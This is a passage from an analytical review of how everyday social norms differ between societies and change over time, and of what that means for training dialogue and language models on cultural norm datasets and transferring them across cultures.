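The last column shows how much each concern depends on the situation. Behaviour that people find vulgar tends to be vulgar wherever it happens, but a laugh that is harmless in a park can be inconsiderate in a library.

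These correlations are very high, but they compare two halves of the world. Each scenario got about 326 answers to the question about concerns, which is fewer than five per society. People in one country could judge a behaviour quite differently from people in neighbouring countries, and the survey would not detect it.

### Shared concerns, different weights

According to the GSEN team, people in different societies see the same problems in a behaviour but rate it differently because their societies give those problems different weight. This explanation draws on Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral judgements to a handful of basic intuitions. Some protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) and others hold groups together (loyalty, authority and purity). Individualistic morality is the priority a society gives to the first set over the second. The team measured it with nine dilemmas,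 such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Societies' scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden.

The researchers expected societies with more individualistic morality to be more permissive in general, because people there value liberty. They expected these societies to be especially tolerant of vulgarity, which violates purity, and less tolerant of inconsiderate behaviour, which violates care. The ratings matched all three predictions. Individualistic morality accounts for 57% of the variance in overall permissiveness, which is a society's average rating across all the scenarios. The main results held when the researchers controlled for income per head, and again when they allowed for similarities between countries that are neighbours or have related languages.

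The 57% concerns a single number per society and leaves open how well the theory predicts any one norm. For that, the team's statistical model is more useful. It estimates how much the rating of a scenario rises for each extra unit of individualistic morality:

0.28 + 0.04V − 0.09I − 0.10I′ − 0.07N′

V and I measure how vulgar and how inconsiderate the behaviour is in general, compared with the average behaviour. I′ and N′ measure how much more inconsiderate and more lacking in sense it is in this situation than it usually is. The size of the published coefficients implies that all four are in standard deviations.

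As an example with invented values for the concerns, suppose that laughing out loud is about average for vulgarity and inconsiderateness overall, but two standard deviations more inconsiderate than usual in a library and one standard deviation less inconsiderate than usual in a park. N′ is zero in both places. Each extra unit of individualistic morality then raises the rating by 0.08 in the library (0.28 − 0.20) and by 0.38 in the park (0.28 + 0.10). Sweden and Ethiopia are 3.2 units apart, so the model predicts that Swedes will rate laughing about 1.2 points higher than Ethiopians do in the park, but only about 0.3 points higher in the library.

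A developer who knew that Ethiopia was stricter overall might make a Swedish system stricter about everything by the average gap of 0.9 points (0.28 × 3.2). In this example, the system would then be about 0.6 points too strict about laughing in the library and still about 0.3 points too lenient about laughing in the park. Real norms can even differ in opposite directions. According to *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, societies with stricter norms about talking at the cinema have looser norms about laughing in the park.

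The model's last term, for lacking sense, works differently from the others. The researchers suspected that where people take less moral guidance from tradition and religion, they rely more on whether a behaviour is common, and so judge odd behaviour more harshly. When they added participants' ratings of how common each scenario was to the model, the term's coefficient shrank from −0.07 to about −0.01, which fits that explanation. What people usually do therefore seems to affect what they approve of, more so in some societies than in others.

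There is also some evidence that people know their own priorities. Across societies, how relevant participants said inconsiderateness was correlated at 0.84 with how strongly it predicted their society's ratings. The correlation was only 0.37 for vulgarity and 0.25 for lacking sense. Asking people what matters to them is therefore a poor substitute for asking them to rate particular cases.

Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026), in *Same flavours, different taste buds*, developed the idea into a more general theory. Each behaviour evokes a certain amount and type of moral concern, and the type is its "flavour". Societies differ in their "tastes", or how sensitive they are to each type. They report that the theory predicts 88% of the variance in the 150 everyday norms across 90 societies, and 76% for 19 contentious matters, such as euthanasia, across 42 societies. If the 88% covers the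 whole grid of scenarios and societies, much of it comes from predicting judgements that people share everywhere, such as preferring talking in a park to shouting at a funeral. A model that gave every society the world average would also do well by that measure. For transfer, the share of variance between societies that the theory predicts would be more useful.

### Tight and loose societies

An older way to describe these differences is to place countries on a scale from tight to loose. Compared with loose cultures, tight cultures have many strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them. *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand, 2011) reported a survey of 6,823 people in 33 nations, conducted between 2000 and 2003. The GSEN builds on this study, and all ten of the GSEN's situations come from it.

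Gelfand's team measured strictness in two ways. First, participants said how far they agreed with six statements about their country, such as that others strongly disapprove when someone acts inappropriately. Second, they rated how acceptable 12 behaviours were in each of 15 situations. A country scored high on "situational constraint" if its participants thought few behaviours were acceptable in most situations.

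The tightness scores from the six statements ranged from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan, with an average of 6.5. Some go against stereotype, with Norway (9.5) scoring higher than Japan (8.6). The three countries in NormGenesis scored 5.1 (the United States), 7.9 (China) and 10.0 (South Korea). Ten of the 33 samples, including Brazil and the Netherlands, were looser than the American one, and four, including India and Malaysia, were tighter than the Korean one. If tightness is what matters, a model trained on the three NormGenesis countries would have to extrapolate to these 14.

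But tightness is a rough guide to particular norms. How strict people say their country is correlated at 0.55 with how strictly they rate actual behaviour, so it accounts for only about 30% of the variance. The six statements are also meant to measure the same thing, but people don't always answer them consistently. Researchers usually want Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, to be at least 0.7. *Reaction to norm transgressions and Islamization threat* reports 0.45 for a Russian sample and 0.49 for a German-speaking one. In *Cultural Tightness-Looseness*, which covers students in Japan, the United States and India, alpha was 0.53 with all six statements and 0.78 without the one about how free people are to decide how to behave. Perhaps many people see no contradiction between having clear rules and having a lot of freedom. Gelfand's team got 0.85, but that was for national averages,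 which smooth out individuals' inconsistencies.

People in tighter countries do not seem to respond more strongly when someone draws their attention to a norm, according to *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, which had tightness scores for 42 countries.

Gelfand's figures also help in judging how many annotators a dataset needs. Nationality explained 13% of the variance between individuals in their answers about tightness and 31% in situational constraint, so most of the variation was between people in the same country. At 31%, the average of three people's scores (the number per country in the study by Havaldar and colleagues) has a reliability of about 0.57. A reliability of 1 would mean that another three people from each country would reproduce the national differences exactly. For the 200 or so people whom Gelfand's team surveyed in each country,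 the reliability is 0.99. With the same number of people, reliability is probably lower in the dialogue datasets, because a dialogue label often rests on one judgement from each person, while situational constraint averages 180 ratings.

### What this means for transfer

On an optimistic reading, most of what a dataset teaches will carry over to other societies. According to the GSEN study, someone who moves abroad and wonders whether a mundane behaviour is appropriate will usually find that the answer is similar to the one at home. A chatbot could reasonably assume the same.

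The remaining differences matter most when they change whether a behaviour counts as a violation. Suppose a dataset labels a behaviour a violation if its average rating is below zero, and one society is 0.8 points stricter than another. A behaviour that scores −1.2 in the looser society and −2.0 in the stricter one is a violation in both, so the label transfers. If the scores are +0.3 and −0.5, it is a violation only in the stricter society, and the label doesn't transfer. The errors will therefore cluster around behaviours that are borderline in at least one society, such as Mina's remark about the server. People are also most likely to want advice about these behaviours, since they rarely ask a chatbot about clear violations such as shouting at a funeral.

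Because the differences follow a pattern, they are both more harmful and easier to fix. Random errors would affect everyone, but a system with Swedish norms would repeatedly be too lenient for Ethiopian users, mostly about the same kinds of behaviour. But a developer who knew how a society weighs each concern could correct for many norms at once, without collecting labels for each one. The developer would still need to know which concerns the behaviour raises, and the survey has no data on this for apologies and forms of address.

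### Who answered and what they rated

The GSEN researchers used convenience samples, surveying people they could reach. The average participant was 27, and about 70% of those whose status is known were students. Students from different societies may have more in common than older people from those societies do, in which case the survey understates how much societies differ.

Eriksson and colleagues, in their work on language models, found that averages for students alone correlated at 0.98 with averages for the full sample in the 54 societies with enough students. But the full sample consists largely of the same students, so the two averages could hardly have differed much. Gelfand's team made a more demanding comparison between separate groups of students and working adults, and found a correlation of 0.83 for tightness. Better evidence comes from nationally representative surveys, whose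 society averages correlated with the GSEN's at 0.73 for attitudes to personal choices such as divorce, 0.74 for gender equality and 0.85 for belief in God. The samples thus seem to reflect real differences between societies, at least on these broad values, but no such check exists for norms about everyday behaviour such as singing on a bus.

Only 15,599 of the 25,422 participants passed the attention checks, and the pass rate differed greatly between societies. The main comparisons between societies changed little when the team used only those who passed.

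The same answer may not mean the same thing in every society. The researchers tested this for the nine dilemmas that measure individualistic morality. The dilemmas formed a single scale in all the societies, but some were biased, meaning that people with the same underlying morality could answer them differently depending on their society. Full measurement invariance therefore does not hold, and the researchers advise caution in comparing scores. The appropriateness ratings may have a similar problem, because people in some countries choose the ends of a scale more readily or tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. Gelfand's team adjusted each person's answers for this, but the GSEN team averaged the unadjusted ratings, so some of the difference in overall permissiveness may reflect how people fill in questionnaires. This affects a society's ranking of the scenarios less, because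 a habit of giving high ratings raises all of them.

For anyone interested in dialogue, the survey's largest gap is its lack of detail about conversation. All 15 behaviours are things a bystander could see or hear, and the survey describes each in a few words. For example, "talk" in "the workplace" doesn't specify who is talking to whom or what they say. No scenario involves an apology, a compliment, a refusal or a choice between formal and familiar address. The team included five contexts that describe the person acting or the people nearby, such as the actor's gender, but left them for a later report. It also acknowledges that concerns about authority and loyalty, which it did not measure, must matter in hierarchical settings.

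Norms of conversation plausibly vary more than those in the survey. Laughing in a library disturbs readers in any country, which would explain why people everywhere call it inconsiderate. A casual verb ending in Korean disturbs people only by convention, and a foreigner who overheard it would not notice anything wrong. If the agreement across 90 societies comes partly from the physical effects of noise, food and crowding, it is weak evidence about honorifics. But general rules, such as showing respect to a senior or owning up to a mistake, may be as widely shared as the rule about libraries, with only the wording differing between societies. The GSEN cannot settle which is right, because its participants never rated anything that one person said to another.

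## How everyday norms have changed over time

A dataset's labels can become outdated even in the country it came from, because people there change their minds about what is acceptable. Measuring how fast this happens requires asking about the same behaviour years apart. None of the dialogue projects has done this, but other researchers have for everyday behaviour, written language and online comments. Most of the norms they studied changed slowly, and some of the exceptions follow a pattern.

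### Twenty years in 22 societies

The GSEN (2023–2024) and the older survey by Gelfand's team (2000–2003) share 120 pairs of a behaviour and a situation, such as crying on a bus. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compares people's ratings of these pairs in the two surveys across 22 societies, or 26 with data that arrived after the planned deadline.

Overall permissiveness hardly changed. After adjusting for age and gender, the researchers found a rise of 0.03 points on a scale five points wide, about a thirtieth of the gap their model predicts between Ethiopia and Sweden today. But the average change is small partly because rises and falls cancel out.

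| Behaviour | Average change, 2000–2003 to 2023–2024 | Societies where the rating rose (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 22 |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 21 |
| Eating | +0.28 | 19 |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 20 |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 13 |
| Bargaining | 0.00 | 9 |
| Singing | 0.00 | 9 |
| Talking | −0.02 | 10 |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 8 |
| Laughing | −0.19 | 9 |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 3 |
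| Flirting | −0.34 | 4 |

Even the largest of these changes, a rise of 0.56 for crying, would leave most labels unchanged. With the cut-off for a violation at zero, the label would change only where crying used to score between −0.56 and zero.

The pattern of change was consistent across the 22 societies, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. However, alpha rises with the number of societies, and with 22 of them, 0.94 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.4 between the changes in any two. Sampling noise lowers that figure, so the true correlation is probably higher. Still, individual societies can depart from the worldwide trend. Laughing became less acceptable on average but more acceptable in nine societies, so a developer who applied the average change everywhere would make the ratings less accurate in those nine.

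Differences in method could easily produce a shift of 0.03. Each participant in the first survey rated every pair, while each participant in the second rated a random selection. The two surveys may also have reached different kinds of people. These differences are less likely to explain why people in nearly every society were more tolerant of crying and less tolerant of flirting in the second survey.

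The researchers point out that two surveys can't show what happened in between. If the change was steady, a dataset from 2013 would have missed about half of it. If attitudes to crying changed only during the pandemic, the same dataset would have missed the whole change, and one from 2003 would have been as accurate in 2019 as when it was new.

### A prediction that failed

Before collecting the data, the team predicted that norms would change over time in the same way that they differ between societies. This prediction followed from Modernization Theory, the view that economic development leads people to care more about liberty and less about tradition and purity. If that view is right, morality should be becoming more individualistic worldwide, and vulgar behaviour more acceptable.

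As the researchers expected, norms became slightly more permissive overall and stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. Contrary to their prediction, norms also became stricter about vulgar behaviour. They suggest that people now see vulgarity as a kind of harm, so someone may care less than before about whether swearing is indecent, but more about whether it upsets the people who hear it.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result and could not test it. They measured how vulgar people find each behaviour only in the new survey, and applied those figures to both periods. The finding is also based on only twelve behaviours. They give flirting and cursing as examples of vulgar behaviour that has become less acceptable, but the average acceptability rating for cursing rose slightly. The rating for flirting may have fallen for a different reason, such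 as greater awareness of harassment.

The failed prediction shows a risk in updating old datasets by formula. A developer who adjusted the old ratings on the assumption that every society is becoming a little more like Sweden would have moved the ratings for flirting in the wrong direction.

### Fifty years in the United States

A longer comparison exists for the United States. In 1974, Price and Bouffard published American college students' ratings of how appropriate 15 behaviours were in 15 situations, such as a class, a date, a church and a lift. They had taken the behaviours from students' diaries. In *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States now and 50 years ago* (2023), Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova repeated the study with 555 American adults recruited online in January 2023. They kept the situations, the 0-to-9 scale and 14 of the behaviours, leaving out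 sleeping because it isn't a conscious act. They added 23 new behaviours and asked how loud, aggressive, space-consuming and pleasurable each one was.

Most of the 14 behaviours had become somewhat less acceptable, and the ratings for fighting and arguing fell furthest. The researchers combined the four qualities into an index from 1 to 5, on which quiet, gentle and pleasant behaviour scores high. The index explained 64% of the variation in how much the ratings had changed. For each point lower on the index, a behaviour's rating fell by an extra 0.55 points. Fighting scores about 1.5 and eating about 3.9, so the trend predicts that the rating for fighting fell about 1.3 points further than the rating for eating. The change depended on how much a behaviour bothers other people, and pleasure had no effect of its own.

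With only 14 behaviours, fighting and arguing probably influence this result strongly. The samples also differ, since the 1974 raters were all students. Eriksson and colleagues reply that in 2023 young and old, graduates and non-graduates, and liberals and conservatives ranked the behaviours almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97. But a correlation stays high even if one group rates everything lower. The general decline could therefore come partly from the difference between the samples, while the sharper decline for disruptive behaviour is more likely to be real.

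Eriksson and colleagues explain this change with what they call moral argument theory. People who hear that a behaviour is harmful or unfair are more likely to change their minds than people who hear that it offends tradition or religion. Over decades, norms that people can defend with arguments about harm gain supporters. If this continues, they expect disruptive behaviour to become even less acceptable.

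The acceptability of arguing fell in both comparisons, so that result is fairly secure. The comparisons seem to give different answers about whether people are becoming more permissive overall because they cover different behaviours. The American list includes fighting, shouting and belching, while the international one includes using headphones and reading newspapers. Neither average would be a good estimate of how fast a dialogue dataset goes out of date, because a dataset has its own mix of behaviours.

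### Spelling by decree and by drift

Dialogue also depends on conventions of wording, which can change at very different speeds. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (Amato, Lacasa and colleagues, 2018) tracked 2,541 Spanish and English forms in books published between 1800 and 2008. The Royal Spanish Academy, which oversees Spanish, had ordered some of the new spellings, and American dictionaries had recommended others. In the remaining cases, writers had drifted from one form to another without direction from any authority.

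The researchers fitted a simple model to each group. Each year, a share γ of writers follow the authority, and most of the others copy whatever mix of old and new forms is already in circulation. If the authority backs the new form, the old form's share of use, o, shrinks as follows:

o(t+1) = (1 − γ) · o(t)

This version leaves out a very small group who keep using the old form. Where no authority favors either form, γ is close to zero. The change then comes from a share c of writers who always use the new form, and c replaces γ in the equation. The last column of the table is calculated from the fitted values.

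| What drove the change | Example | Forms | Fitted share per year | Time for the old form's share to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order from the Academy | *quando* to *cuando* ("when") | 23 | γ = 0.2 | About 3 years |
| Advice from dictionaries | *centre* to *center* | 900 | γ = 0.02 | About 34 years |
| No authority | *colgase* to *colgara* (past subjunctive of "hang") | 1,571 | c = 0.005 | About 140 years |

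The spellings that the Academy introduced in 1815 and 1954 replaced the old ones at about the same rate, so the speed of change depended little on the period. The older subjunctive ending declined without an authority's intervention, from about 80% of uses to about 20% over two centuries.

Amato and colleagues chose only forms that did change, so their results don't show how many conventions stay the same. Spelling is also easy to regulate because an academy can order printers to write *cuando*. Nobody has that kind of control over how warmly people apologise. The closest parallel in conversation is probably wording that an employer or a ministry can prescribe, such as the titles staff use for one another.

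### Strong feelings and disagreement on Reddit

Votes in online communities record what members approve of, so they can be used to follow norms over months. *VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 English-language Reddit communities on gender, politics, science and finance from 2019 to 2023. It examined six qualities of comments: politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and length.

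A comment may be popular because of its timing or content rather than its tone. To isolate tone, the researchers had a language model rewrite comments so that only one quality changed, for example by turning "ty!" into "thank you". A second model, trained on a community's real votes, then predicted the score of each version. If the formal version scores higher, the community prefers formality. In tests on pairs of real comments, the second model picked the more popular one about 74% of the time.

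They then used the data up to 2021 to predict how norms would change afterwards. Norms changed more where a community felt strongly about a quality and where its members agreed less about it. This fits an older idea in social science that strong feelings without consensus lead to conflict, which leads to change.

However, the effect is weak. Strength of feeling and agreement together explain 9% to 28% of the variation in change, depending on the quality. Strength of feeling accounts for most of that, and adding agreement raises the share by at most six percentage points. Park and colleagues also measured change in how strongly a community feels, which need not affect any label. For example, a community that goes from mildly disliking rudeness to hating it would still label the same comments as violations.

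Their charts also show norms changing and then changing back. In the Republican and Democratic communities, approval of humour and supportiveness rose steeply around the 2020 presidential election and then declined until 2023. Surveys in only 2019 and 2023 could have missed most of this. The timing is similar in both communities, but the election may not have caused the changes.

Norms also changed when people moved between forums. In 2021, some members of r/wallstreetbets, a rowdy investment forum, left to found a less toxic one. The new forum became more supportive and less jokey, while the opposite happened in the old one. Both trends could have occurred without anyone changing their mind, since the people who disliked the jokes may have left.

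### Why norms change

Leibo and colleagues note that a society's norms can also change when an older generation gives way to a younger one with different views. Gelfand, Nunn and Gavrilets (2024), in a review of research on norms, describe an example from two beer-review websites. New users adopted the words that were current when they joined, such as "aroma" or later "smell", and kept using them, so the community's language changed as newcomers arrived. The GSEN comparison may partly reflect the same process, since the average participant in the new survey was about five years old at the time of the first.

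Norms can change much faster when people learn what others think. The review describes a study in Saudi Arabia, where most young married men supported women working outside the home but greatly underestimated how many other men did. Months after researchers corrected this belief, more women were working or looking for work. Leibo and colleagues explain that people who dislike a norm may keep quiet because they expect disapproval. Once a few speak up, others find it easier to do so, and the norm can collapse quickly. In one experiment that Gelfand and colleagues cite, groups agreed on a convention, then researchers planted members who pushed for a different one. The majority switched when the planted members made up about a quarter of the group.

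Mathematical models in the same review suggest that tight cultures resist change for longer but change faster once it begins. If that is right, a dataset of South Korean norms could stay accurate for longer than an American one and then go out of date more suddenly. The effect also depends on what annotators are asked. When a majority that had hidden its opinion starts to express it, labels based on what annotators believe their society thinks will change, but labels based on their own opinions may not.

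Laws can also change beliefs about norms. *How laws affect the perception of norms* found that a pandemic lockdown law strongly affected what people thought the social norm was. The law may have made those who still broke the rule look more extreme, which would change the norm itself, or people may have learned from it what others already thought. But laws often backfire. Gelfand and colleagues cite research on several landmark American laws of the later twentieth century, which found that public values moved away from the law's aim every time. Leibo and colleagues argue that even when a law works, people may at first obey it only in front of someone who could enforce it, and come to agree with it later. The date of a new law is therefore a poor guide to when a dataset's labels need revising.

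**Technology** can change the norms for old situations and create new ones. Headphones are a likely case, since wearing them looks less rude when many more people do it. But wider use can't explain everything in the table, since reading a newspaper also became more acceptable while newspapers were losing readers. Social media may also affect how readily people criticise one another. Leibo and colleagues describe a study in which users who got more likes and shares for posts expressing disapproval later wrote more of them.

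### Which entries are likely to age first

None of these studies followed labelled conversations, so applying their findings to dialogue datasets is inference. Borderline cases in which a speaker's behaviour bothers somebody else are probably the most likely to have outdated labels. People may now dispute an "adhered" label for a boss who teases a junior in front of colleagues, or for a colleague who flirts or picks an argument. The norms that Fung and colleagues took from *Friends* are worth checking for this, since that series ended soon after the first international survey. Labels for shows of emotion may now be too strict, such as a "violated" label for an employee who cries while apologising.

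Entries that involve technology, such as a rule against making a serious apology by text message, should also become outdated quickly. So should entries about wording that institutions control, such as job titles and gendered terms, because an institution's decision could make a label wrong within a few years. Korean verb endings will probably change more slowly, because speakers use them everywhere, not only where an employer sets the rules.

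Norms that people follow mainly because they think everyone else believes in them are the hardest to predict. A norm against correcting a senior colleague in a meeting could look stable in surveys of what people think others expect, and then disappear within a few years. Asking annotators for their own views as well would give some warning of such a change.

Broad rules with wide support should last longest. The rule that Mina should admit to sending the wrong file will probably hold for decades. A rule about whether she may also mention the server is less certain to last, because her colleagues might already disagree about it.

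## Experiments that train on some cultures or norms and test on others

The obvious way to measure transfer is to train a model on norm-annotated dialogue from some societies and test it on dialogue from a society left out of training. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. NormDial has matching Chinese and American halves that would allow a version of it, but Li and colleagues used them to test existing models. Hong and colleagues tested whether training on NormGenesis generalises to conversations from a new source, but not whether it generalises to a new society. The closest experiments use short scenarios, multiple-choice questions or invented norms instead of real conversations.

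### Learning a task's format and learning a culture's norms

If a model labels Malaysian workplace apologies more accurately after training on Korean ones, it may only have learned the format: that the answer must be one of three labels, that most turns are "not relevant", and that "it depends" scores nothing. It may have learned norms that Koreans and Malaysians share, such as owning up to a mistake. Or it may have become better at specifically Malaysian norms, which Korean data could cause only indirectly, for example by leading the model to use what it had already read about Malaysia.

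A model that learns the task format will score higher, but this doesn't help someone in Kuala Lumpur who wants to apologise to a manager. Learning the norms that two societies share does help, but a model that has learned nothing else will fail wherever their norms differ.

Two comparisons help explain why a model improves when given examples from the society it is tested on. If those examples help no more than examples from elsewhere, the model has probably learned little specific to that society. If the gain disappears when researchers ask the same questions in another form, the model mostly learned the form.

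### Sixty-seven countries in training, eight in the test

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an experiment that tests models on held-out societies. It turns the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to national customs, into 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do with it. The documented norm is to put it aside and open it later. All the prompts are in English, so the language doesn't vary with the country.

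The researchers kept eight countries out of training and fine-tuned three models on about 6,000 scenarios from the other 67. They then tested the models on new scenarios from both groups of countries. They used two other language models to judge whether each answer matched the documented norm, and these judgments agreed with those of human annotators about 86% of the time.

| Model | Countries in training: before, after | Gain | Held-out countries: before, after | Gain |
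|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6%, 70.4% | 11.8 | 60.2%, 67.0% | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.9%, 73.9% | 10.0 | 62.5%, 70.5% | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 73.7%, 78.2% | 4.5 | 73.7%, 77.3% | 3.6 |

Between 58% and 80% of the gain carried over to countries that the models had not trained on. This is encouraging, but the experiment can't show how much of that gain came from learning the format of the answers. The reference answers in training all commit to one recommendation, and a model that learns to do the same will match the documented norm more often in every country. The extra gain on the training countries, at most five points, is a rough estimate of what the models learned about those countries specifically. For Gemma and Qwen, it is small enough to be due to chance.

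In a second version of the training, Arif and colleagues added prompts that state a false norm, such as that Indonesians open presents at once, and trained the models to correct it. The models gave the right answer in spite of a false norm 16% to 47% of the time before training and 85% to 93% of the time afterwards. After training, they did just as well on the held-out countries as on the others. The skill transferred in full because doubting a stated norm doesn't depend on the country, which makes this a case of pure task learning.

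The test format also affects how much a model seems to know. When the models chose between two options without being told the country, they picked the documented behaviour 70% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they had to write their own advice, again without the country, it matched the documented behaviour 40% to 52% of the time. A model can therefore score well on a two-option test while ignoring which society the question is about.

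### Twelve examples from one Arab country

*Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a few examples from one Arab country improve a model's answers about the others. It uses ArabCulture, a dataset of about 3,200 statements on daily life in 13 countries. Each statement has one correct ending and two wrong ones. In one Algerian item, a mother makes something as a good omen after a happy event, and the possible endings are date cookies, drinks and *khfaf*, a kind of doughnut.

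The researchers tested two multilingual models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and two built mainly for Arabic, ALLaM-7B and SILMA-9B. Each model received 12 examples from a single country, one for each topic, such as food, weddings and idioms. The researchers used two methods: in-context learning, which puts the examples in the prompt, and DITTO, which trains the model to prefer the demonstrated answers to its own. They then tested every model on multiple-choice questions and on a completion test that uses the probability the model gives to the correct ending.

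The table shows gains in percentage points over the untrained model, averaged over all 13 countries as targets.

| Source of the 12 examples | All models, methods and tests | Qwen, multiple choice, DITTO | Gemma, multiple choice, DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | 5.0 | 17.0 | 31.8 |
| Jordan | 4.9 | 18.9 | 33.9 |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.7 | 16.8 | 28.2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 4.4 | 17.8 | 27.5 |
| Algeria | 4.4 | 16.7 | 25.3 |
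| Morocco | 4.3 | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| Sudan | 3.8 | 19.0 | 15.1 |
| Libya | 3.3 | 15.1 | 33.6 |
| Tunisia | 3.3 | 17.2 | 20.6 |
| Palestine | 3.2 | 18.0 | 24.9 |
| Lebanon | 2.7 | 18.4 | 7.2 |
| Egypt | 2.5 | 17.6 | 28.3 |
| Yemen | 1.6 | 18.6 | 5.7 |

Almheiri and colleagues conclude that cultural knowledge transfers across the region. But a country that was a good source for one model was often a bad one for another. Yemeni examples helped Gemma the least but were among the most helpful for Qwen. Across the 13 countries, the last two columns have a correlation of about −0.5. If the examples were teaching the models about Arab life, roughly the same countries should have helped both the most.

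Another possible explanation is that the 12 examples showed Gemma how to answer this form of question. On multiple choice, where guessing gives 33%, Gemma began at 35% and Qwen at 52%. With DITTO, Gemma gained an average of 23 points and Qwen 18. The two Arabic models began at about 70% and gained about one point or less. Gemma was trained on so much of the web that it probably learned something about Arab customs, so its low starting score was probably due to the form of the question.

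The completion test results support the same conclusion. DITTO raised Qwen's multiple-choice score by 17.6 points but its completion score by only 0.3, although both tests used the same statements. However, the completion test may just be insensitive, since even the Arabic models scored only 32% to 36% on it.

A better check is whether a country's own examples help more than those from other Arab countries. The study's country-by-country results for Qwen, with the examples in the prompt, allow this comparison. On multiple choice, a country's own examples raised Qwen's score for that country by 17.9 points on average, and other Arab countries' examples raised it by 17.7, almost the same amount. On completion, the gains were 4.8 and 2.7 points, and a country's own examples did better for 12 of the 13 countries. That two-point advantage may reflect cultural learning, but it could also come from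 a shared writing style if the same people wrote the examples and the test items.

Similarity between countries was a weak predictor of the gains. The researchers measured it by converting each country's statements into numerical representations of their meaning and comparing them. On multiple choice, the average correlation between similarity and gain ranged from 0.07 to 0.33 for the multilingual models and from −0.27 to −0.05 for the Arabic ones. Distance between capitals was no better a predictor. This may be partly because the similarity measure compares what the statements are about, so two countries with opposite rules about who pays for a wedding could be rated very similar.

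The researchers also examined how distinctly Qwen represents each country internally. After training on examples from the United Arab Emirates, the model distinguished Emirati items more clearly and other countries' items about as well as before. Its answers improved for all the countries. The researchers read this as a sign that training on one culture benefits others, but learning the format would produce the same result.

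### Why American examples helped

If 12 Arab examples mostly teach the format, then examples from anywhere should work too. To test this, Almheiri and colleagues used 12 examples from the United States and 12 each from Aceh and Papua, which are at opposite ends of Indonesia, and tested Qwen and ALLaM on the Arab questions again.

| Source of the 12 examples | Qwen, in the prompt | Qwen, DITTO | ALLaM, in the prompt | ALLaM, DITTO |
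|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 51.7% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| Arab countries (average) | 69.3% | 69.2% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| United States | 68.7% | 69.9% | 65.6% | 73.3% |
| Aceh | 69.1% | 67.2% | 65.6% | 72.6% |
| Papua | 71.1% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 71.9% |

For Qwen, examples from outside the Arab world worked about as well as Arab ones. For ALLaM, Arab examples in the prompt made the answers much worse, while Papuan ones made them slightly better. Knowledge of Arab culture seems unlikely to explain ALLaM's results.

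The researchers say that American examples transferred best among the non-Arab ones, but this is true only with DITTO, where the American set led the Indonesian sets by 0.7 to 2.8 points. When the examples were in the prompt, those from Papua transferred best for both models. Each place also had only one set of 12 examples, so the differences could reflect which examples the researchers happened to choose.

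Their explanation is that 7 of the 12 American examples neither conflicted with Arab values nor were specific to the United States. Such examples plausibly do less damage, but the paper gives no matching count for the Indonesian sets, so the figure of seven can't explain the difference. Aceh is also overwhelmingly Muslim, so its customs around marriage and death probably conflict with Arab ones less often than American customs do. If compatibility mattered most, the Aceh examples should have done best. The explanation also doesn't cover the other five American examples, which apparently did little harm.

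A few small experiments would settle much of this. The researchers could train one model on the seven compatible examples, another on the five others, and a third on 12 multiple-choice questions about chemistry. If the chemistry questions also raised Qwen to 69%, the gain would not be due to culture.

Until someone runs that test, the most likely explanation for nearly all of the multiple-choice gain is familiarity with the task. The study's headline result, an average improvement of about 10% for multilingual models, combines those large multiple-choice gains with completion gains of at most about three points. It is therefore weak evidence on whether a model trained on Egyptian manners would follow Omani manners any better.

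### The same questions in a different form

In *Zhyper*, Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025) happen to provide the other comparison, between two forms of the same question. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on popular questions and answers from Reddit forums about 14 countries, such as r/AskAGerman, and tested it on CulturalBench, which has questions about many more countries. The easy version has four options per question, and the hard version turns each option into a true-or-false statement.

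| Method | Countries in training: easy, hard | Held-out countries: easy, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 58.6%, 35.0% | 53.9%, 30.5% |
| Untrained model, told to play a role | 64.3%, 32.8% | 63.9%, 29.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all the countries | 66.2%, 28.3% | 64.9%, 29.1% |
| Zhyper | 70.2%, 40.4% | 67.8%, 36.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the easy score on held-out countries by 11 points and lowered the hard score by about one point. The easy gain alone does not show that the model learned something about those countries, because a short instruction to play a role, with no training, produced almost the same pattern. Even for the countries in the training data, fine-tuning lowered the hard score by more than six points.

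Zhyper, the researchers' own method, did better. It uses a written description of a culture to adjust the model's weights. It raised both scores, and the hard score on held-out countries rose by about six points. Because scores rose in both forms, the gain is probably not just a matter of format. But Zhyper gets a description of each held-out country, so the result shows that a model can learn to use such descriptions, not that knowledge of Germany carries over to Vietnam. Putting the description in an untrained model's prompt raised the hard score by only one point, so the training did help.

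The more recent *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few examples can help a great deal even with open-ended answers. The researchers trained a model to write down the norms that apply to a situation, which a second model then uses in its reply. The training data cover 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. For their own held-out set, the researchers split the data by norm rather than by country, so a test item may concern a country in the training data, or a norm much like one in it.

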